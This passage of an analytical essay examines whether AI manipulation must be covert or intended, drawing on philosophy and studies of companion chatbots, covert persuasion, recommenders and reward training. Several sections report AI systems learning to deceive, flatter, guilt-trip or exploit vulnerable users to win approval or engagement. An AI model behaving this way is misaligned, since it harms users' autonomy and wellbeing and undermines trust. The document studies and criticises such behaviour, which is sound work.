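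The legal scholar Lex Zard, in *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024), defends the hiddenness requirement differently. The influence may be visible while the manipulator's role or intentions stay hidden. Zard borrows from Klenk the idea that manipulators can be careless, and counts an influence as manipulation if someone intended some aspect of it to stay hidden from the target, or disregarded the fact that it was hidden. For example, friends and relatives may engage in "negging", making people feel bad about themselves to get them to do something, half unconsciously and without any plan to hide it.

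Zard's definition covers many real cases that look open. People can see a targeted advert without knowing who paid for it or what it exploits. The definition doesn't cover Klenk's examples as he describes them, because he stipulates that Zaire understands what is going on. The bigger problem is the phrase "some aspect". Nobody is aware of every aspect of any influence, and most people who try to persuade others don't think about which aspects go unnoticed. The definition therefore risks counting much ordinary conversation as manipulation, which was Klenk's complaint about hiddenness.

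### Guilt at the end of a conversation

Ruth's companion is based on real behaviour. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), studied how six companion apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, responded to users who said goodbye. A GPT model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before sending a farewell chosen at random. The researchers collected 200 responses per app, 1,200 in all, and two coders sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some responses implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

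All of these tactics are visible on the screen. The user in this part of the research was another program, so the conversations can't show that the apps manipulated any person. On the hidden-influence account, they could at most show a manipulative practice. Even that depends on what the companies wanted and whether users would realise it, neither of which is in the transcripts. Klenk makes a similar point about the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation.

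For Roessler and her co-authors, whether Ruth was manipulated depends on what she knew. If she wrongly thinks her companion will miss her, the message deceives her. If she knows that it is only software, but not that the company keeps such messages because they prolong conversations, the purpose is hidden and the company is still manipulating her. If she knows that as well and feels guilty anyway, nothing important is hidden. It would be strange to call this coercion, because she can close the app whenever she likes. The account implies that she stayed up for a bad reason.

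Zard would agree about the hidden purpose, and could add that Ruth may not know why the app used guilt on her in particular. Klenk would say that the company manipulates her regardless of what she knows, if it chose the message because it works and not because it gives her a reason to stay.

The disagreement matters most if the company adds a label saying, "Our app writes these messages to keep you talking." Roessler and her co-authors hold that the messages are no longer manipulative if Ruth understands the label. Klenk's account implies that they still are, because the company is sending the same messages for the same reason. His view seems closer to what most people would say about a company that labels its guilt trips but keeps sending them. But the hidden-influence account better explains why Ruth would feel manipulated if she learned the company's purpose only afterwards.

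### Covertness as one sign among several

AI researchers have mostly avoided deciding whether manipulation must be hidden by listing several signs of manipulation. In 2021 Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind counted influence as manipulative if it bypasses rationality, tricks people or puts pressure on them. They reasoned that a broad definition is safer, but admitted that theirs might be "too wide-ranging".

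Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on persuasive generative AI contrasts rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasoning, with manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. The mechanisms it discusses include a lack of transparency, building rapport and personalising messages. Google DeepMind's report on the ethics of advanced AI assistants, also from 2024, discusses manipulation alongside other techniques of influence, including deception, coercion and exploitation.

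Later writers have taken both sides. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, links to the DeepMind paper on persuasion but defines manipulation more narrowly, as deceiving people rather than giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation much as Susser and colleagues would, as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective. In practice, they identify it using a list of 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority, and many of these tactics can work openly. An openly flattering chatbot would therefore count as manipulative under their list but not under their definition.

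Klenk objects that such lists inherit the faults of every item on them and don't explain what the items have in common. They also make it harder to choose a remedy, since a disclaimer may address a hidden aim but do nothing about pressure. This is a serious problem for a theory of manipulation, but it matters less to a safety team, which may be happy to flag too many cases and have people review them.

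### Covert persuasion and disclosure in experiments

The longest test of covert AI persuasion found very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

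Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force people to sit through a persuasive conversation. That seems right for politics, which many people may seldom raise with a chatbot. But the experiment doesn't show that hiding an influence makes it weaker, because the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, while the open one could argue about it throughout. A covert chatbot wouldn't have to wait if someone asked it which medication to take, since the user would already have raised the subject.

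Smith and colleagues tested what happens when people learn about a hidden aim during a conversation. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as taking high risks with their money. About half used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the chatbot's third reply that it could be manipulative. DISARM also tagged suspect replies, and users could click to see the tactic, the phrase that carried it and the hidden incentive it might serve. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it.

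This is good evidence for the central idea of the hidden-influence account, that people can discount an influence once they know about it. It is weaker evidence for disclosure as a policy. The interface revealed an aim and also labelled the chatbot manipulative, and Smith and colleagues didn't test it on an honest chatbot, so some of the effect may have been general distrust. The warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than their intention to follow its advice. Only 4.6% of the messages people sent before or after the interface appeared challenged the chatbot's motives.

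The tags' accuracy also depended on the interface having access to the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which it wouldn't have outside the laboratory. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. A company that wants to manipulate its users is unlikely to share the plan. Effective disclosure would therefore need rules that make companies reveal what they have told their systems to do, which would put much of the burden back on them, as Klenk wants.

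### What effect sizes can show

These numbers don't directly measure the loss of authorship that worries Roessler and her co-authors, because a change in belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The open conversation that moved opinion by 21 points may have wronged nobody if it gave people honest reasons. The covert chatbot barely moved the average but may still have interfered with how some participants made up their minds.

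The same applies to research on how persuasive AI has become. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems beat world championship debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The systems seem to be more persuasive mainly because they supply more information faster. If the information is accurate and the aim is open, this is rational persuasion on a very large scale.

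Effect sizes still help to establish whether a reasonable person should expect a practice to work, which is part of what makes it a manipulative practice, and how much harm it does, which matters under the EU ban. The most informative experiments compare the same influence with and without disclosure. If an effect mostly disappears when people learn the aim, as it did with DISARM, it probably depended on their not knowing. If the effect persists, people may have had good reasons to change their minds. But it would also persist if Ruth read the label, understood it and stayed up out of guilt anyway, and researchers can't distinguish these cases with a belief scale.

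## Whether an AI system can manipulate when nobody intends it

Roessler and her co-authors say that manipulation requires somebody to intend the influence to be hidden, because people expect accidents but not meddling. Machine learning makes this condition hard to apply. A company can give a system a goal and leave it to find the means, and if those means are covert and exploitative, perhaps nobody chose them. Roessler and her co-authors come close to this problem in the shorter of their 2019 papers, where they say that online manipulation could just as easily be called "automated manipulation".

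### A recommender that maximises watch time

Suppose a video site trains its recommender to maximise the time people spend watching. The system learns that Omar finishes what he starts, so it recommends long series to him. By the ninth episode of a documentary he is bored, but he stays up until two to finish it because he has already watched six hours. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example of how a system could exploit the sunk cost fallacy, people's reluctance to abandon something they have already put time into.

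Omar can see the videos, and he knows roughly that the site's operators want him to keep watching. He doesn't know that the system offers him series because of how he reacts to unfinished things. For Susser and colleagues, an influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The influence on Omar easily meets that test, since even the engineers may not know about it. The vulnerability is his reluctance to waste the six hours. The system targets that vulnerability closely, since it gives short clips instead to viewers who lose interest quickly.

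The remaining condition is intention. The company intends to influence Omar, but it never chose to exploit the sunk cost fallacy or to hide this from him. Applied strictly, the account implies that nobody has manipulated him. If an employee had secretly written a rule giving long series to people who can't leave things unfinished, showing Omar the same videos at the same hour would have been manipulation, even though he would understand his own decision no better or worse.

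### What systems learn in training

Carroll and colleagues explain how training could produce such behaviour, but they report no experiment of their own. Williams, Carroll and colleagues later ran one, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and used approval from simulated users as the reward. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive these users to get their approval.

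When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users, though nobody had programmed them to, and behaved properly with the rest. This makes the problem easy to miss, because most of the conversations an inspector sampled would look fine. Further safety training, or using another model to filter out bad responses, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

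Those models are old now, but El and Zou found a similar pattern in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had language models compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users, and trained them on what the audiences preferred. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were told to stay truthful. The audiences in both experiments were simulated, so the results show what training can reward, but not how many real people the models would mislead.

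In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, a milder case but one that affected real users. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal keeping flattery in check. Users could see the flattery, so it wasn't clearly covert, but they had little way of knowing that the model had learned to agree with them from other people's ratings.

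The evidence on recommenders is less direct. Carroll and colleagues point out that platforms have had to demote angry posts and clickbait deliberately, as one would expect if their systems had learned that such material holds attention. But the need to demote it may also reflect what people choose to post and share. An audit of Twitter by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, published in 2025, found that ranking by engagement showed people more angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed did, and that users didn't prefer the political posts it selected. So the ranking didn't match users' stated preferences, though that alone doesn't make it manipulative.

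### Looking for the intention in the company

The simplest way to keep the intention condition is to say that the company manipulates Omar and the recommender is its tool. This works if an analyst discovers what the system does to people like him and the managers keep it running without saying anything, because from then on they are hiding what it does.

Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), summarise an argument by Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt that manipulation by systems built to maximise engagement is emergent. On this view, nobody can trace it to any individual's intentions, stated or unstated, and it is more like collective action. An investigator could interview everyone at a video site and find only people trying to raise watch time.

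Even the idea of a manipulative practice requires somebody who meant to hide something. The idea seems to fit cases where nobody intends to manipulate, because it depends on what a reasonable person should expect, and a company that trains a system on watch time or user approval should by now expect it to find some people's weaknesses. But a reasonable person has to expect *manipulation*, and if nobody intends the influence to be hidden, there is no manipulation to expect, however much hidden influence there is.

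A small change would fix this problem by treating hiddenness that a company foresaw, or should have foreseen, as intended. The change has a precedent in the philosopher Marcia Baron's view, which Carroll and colleagues cite, that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. Including what a company should have foreseen is important because, if only actual knowledge counted, companies would be safer not looking, and they already have reasons not to. Carroll and colleagues note that outside researchers can rarely study a recommender without its owner's permission, and that the owner would suffer if the researchers found manipulation.

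The revised standard covers the video site, but it is harder to apply to smaller users of the same technology. Klenk discusses automated A/B testing, in which a tool shows different versions of a web page to different visitors and then adopts whichever works best. Suppose a florist switches it on, and the winning page makes her flower subscription very hard to cancel. She wanted to sell flowers and never thought about how the page would sell them. It would be harsh to say that she should have foreseen this, though less harsh to say it of the firm that sold her the tool.

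### Intention for machines

Carroll and colleagues look for something like intention in the system itself. They analyse manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine these into a definition, because requiring any one of them causes problems.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a diagram of the system's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and the reward. If a path runs from a decision to the reward through a person's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. In Omar's case, tonight's recommendation affects how invested he feels, which affects how long he watches tomorrow. A recommender trained on total reward over many days can increase that reward by making him feel invested, whereas one trained only on the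 next click has much less incentive to. Some platforms have considered optimising for longer-term measures, partly to reduce clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues observe that this could encourage slower manipulation that is harder to detect.

But a system may never act on an incentive, perhaps because it has had too little training. So Carroll and colleagues add intent, to separate systematic patterns from flukes. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about machine minds and doesn't excuse designers.

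One approach they discuss, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, is roughly that an agent intends an action if it had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them, judged by the agent's own model of the world and its own goals. This is hard to check in a language model because its model of the world isn't written down anywhere. Another approach is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. If Omar lost interest in long series and the recommender switched to cliffhangers, that would suggest it was pursuing his attention and hadn't come to recommend shipwrecks just by chance.

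Carroll and colleagues largely agree with Roessler and her co-authors about covertness. Carroll's group thinks it is probably necessary for manipulation and defines it as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. They warn that asking people isn't a reliable way to measure it, since people may misunderstand the system or simply agree that it influenced them. Measuring harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and it isn't clear what that is for a recommender. Omar might have seen a random selection of videos, a competitor's recommendations or no videos at all.

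Language models can acquire manipulative behaviour in two ways, according to Carroll and colleagues. They can imitate manipulative people in their training text, which includes novels, or they can learn whatever wins approval when developers train them on human ratings. A rater may approve a wrong answer because it sounds confident. Imitation fits the idea of intent less well, because a model that repeats a guilt trip from a novel may not be planning anything.

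Carroll and colleagues admit that there is no agreed way to measure intent in machines. But systems in training often try actions at random. If a definition of manipulation leaves out intent, a single random action could count as manipulation, provided that it was covert and harmful and the system had an incentive to take it.

Even a perfect measure of machine intent, as Carroll and colleagues define it, wouldn't satisfy the hidden-influence account, which requires an intention to *hide* and not only to *influence*. The recommender might plan carefully to keep Omar watching without representing what he knows about it. A chatbot rewarded for approval comes much closer to what Roessler and her co-authors had in mind if users mark it down whenever they notice a tactic, because it then has an incentive to keep them from noticing. But this covers only some of the cases that worry people.

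### Leaving intention out

Klenk's indifference account, as given in his 2021 article, sets two conditions for manipulative action. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. The manipulator doesn't have to intend to hide anything or wish anyone ill. Someone can even believe that you have excellent reasons to do what they want and still manipulate you, if they don't care whether their method helps you see those reasons.

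His test is to ask whether the influencer would have chosen the same method if it had revealed no reasons. He applies it to the "Mindful Moments" messages that the meditation app Headspace sends to its users. If the designers would have sent them anyway because they increase use of the app, the messages are manipulative. (The article accidentally gives the answers the wrong way round, but this is clearly what the account implies.)

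This version still requires someone to have an aim. In 2024 Klenk suggested that the account could also apply to things that have a function. The function of a "watch next video" suggestion might be to keep people watching, whatever any employee intended. If the suggestion's function isn't to reveal reasons, it is manipulative. Omar's recommender therefore manipulates him, and the florist's page manipulates her customers. Accidental influence still doesn't count, because it isn't directed at any goal.

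Klenk accepts that his account makes manipulation very common. It covers many ordinary sales, since sellers often don't care whether they are revealing a buyer's reasons, and many things parents do with small children. He replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, so it isn't a problem that his account covers so many cases. This reply is consistent, but it makes the label "manipulative" much less informative. If Omar's recommender is manipulative in the same sense as a father who gets his toddler into a coat by making it a race, we still need to know what is wrong with the recommender.

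Klenk's account also seems to count some influences that don't look like manipulation. He mentions dressing up for a job interview as an influence that is not persuasion, coercion or manipulation. But most candidates choose the suit because it works, not to reveal reasons for hiring them, so his account seems to count it as manipulation. Or suppose the florist's testing tool finds that a clearer price list sells more flowers and adopts it only for that reason. The account then apparently makes an honest price list manipulative.

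Klenk himself raises the most serious version of this objection for AI, which is that generative AI might be *necessarily* manipulative. In 2021 he suggested that machines may be unable to aim at revealing reasons because they don't grasp what a reason is. On that view, a chatbot that correctly warns you not to mix two medicines would be manipulating you. Klenk agrees that this result would be unhelpful. Thinking in terms of functions may avoid it, since a system trained to give accurate explanations plausibly has the function of revealing reasons, whether or not it understands them.

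The philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson make a different proposal in "Manipulative machines", the paper on which Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) is based. They imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to show people videos and adverts that interest them. Without the engineer expecting it, the algorithm learns to show far-right calls for insurrection alongside adverts for guns, because both sympathisers and horrified opponents keep watching.

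Pepp and colleagues set two conditions for manipulation. The behaviour must tend to influence people by bypassing their rational decision-making, and this tendency must be part of the explanation of why the behaviour is there. The algorithm meets the second condition, since it shows the videos partly because they hold people who wouldn't rationally have chosen to watch them. The condition rules out cases like that of Daniel, who has been sober for three months after leaving a relationship built on drinking. He sees a stranger in a restaurant who happens to look like his former partner, and the sight fills him with a desire to get drunk. The stranger doesn't manipulate him, because the effect on Daniel is no part of why the stranger looks that way.

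This condition separates meddling from accident, which is much of what Roessler and her co-authors wanted intention to do. It also deals with the random action that troubled Carroll and colleagues. When a system first tries a tactic by chance, the tactic's effect on people doesn't explain why the system used it, but it does once training has reinforced the tactic. The florist's clear price list doesn't count as manipulation, because it doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning.

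Pepp and colleagues call the algorithm the manipulator, but they place the duty to take precautions on the company that releases it. One may doubt whether an algorithm can be a manipulator. Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), avoids the question by separating manipulative behaviour from *manipulated* behaviour, which he defines as behaviour that an injustice explains in the right way. He argues that Othello's belief in his wife's infidelity would have the same thing wrong with it if Iago were a robot. This fits Omar's case well, since his position doesn't depend on what the engineers were thinking. But Klenk allows the injustice to be trivial and expects to find one in every case we would call manipulation, so his definition gives little help with disputed cases.

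Roessler and her co-authors couldn't adopt the view of Pepp and colleagues in full, because they deny that manipulation is a matter of bypassing reason. But they could borrow the explanatory condition and say that a hidden influence is manipulative if it persists partly because people don't notice it. Whether the recommender manipulates Omar would then depend on what he would do if he knew. If he would go to bed, his ignorance is part of why long series keep him watching, and so part of why the system keeps offering them. If he would watch the last five episodes anyway, the influence doesn't depend on being hidden, and his case is like the open guilt trip. The company could find out by telling some viewers why they are being shown a series and comparing how long they and other viewers keep watching.
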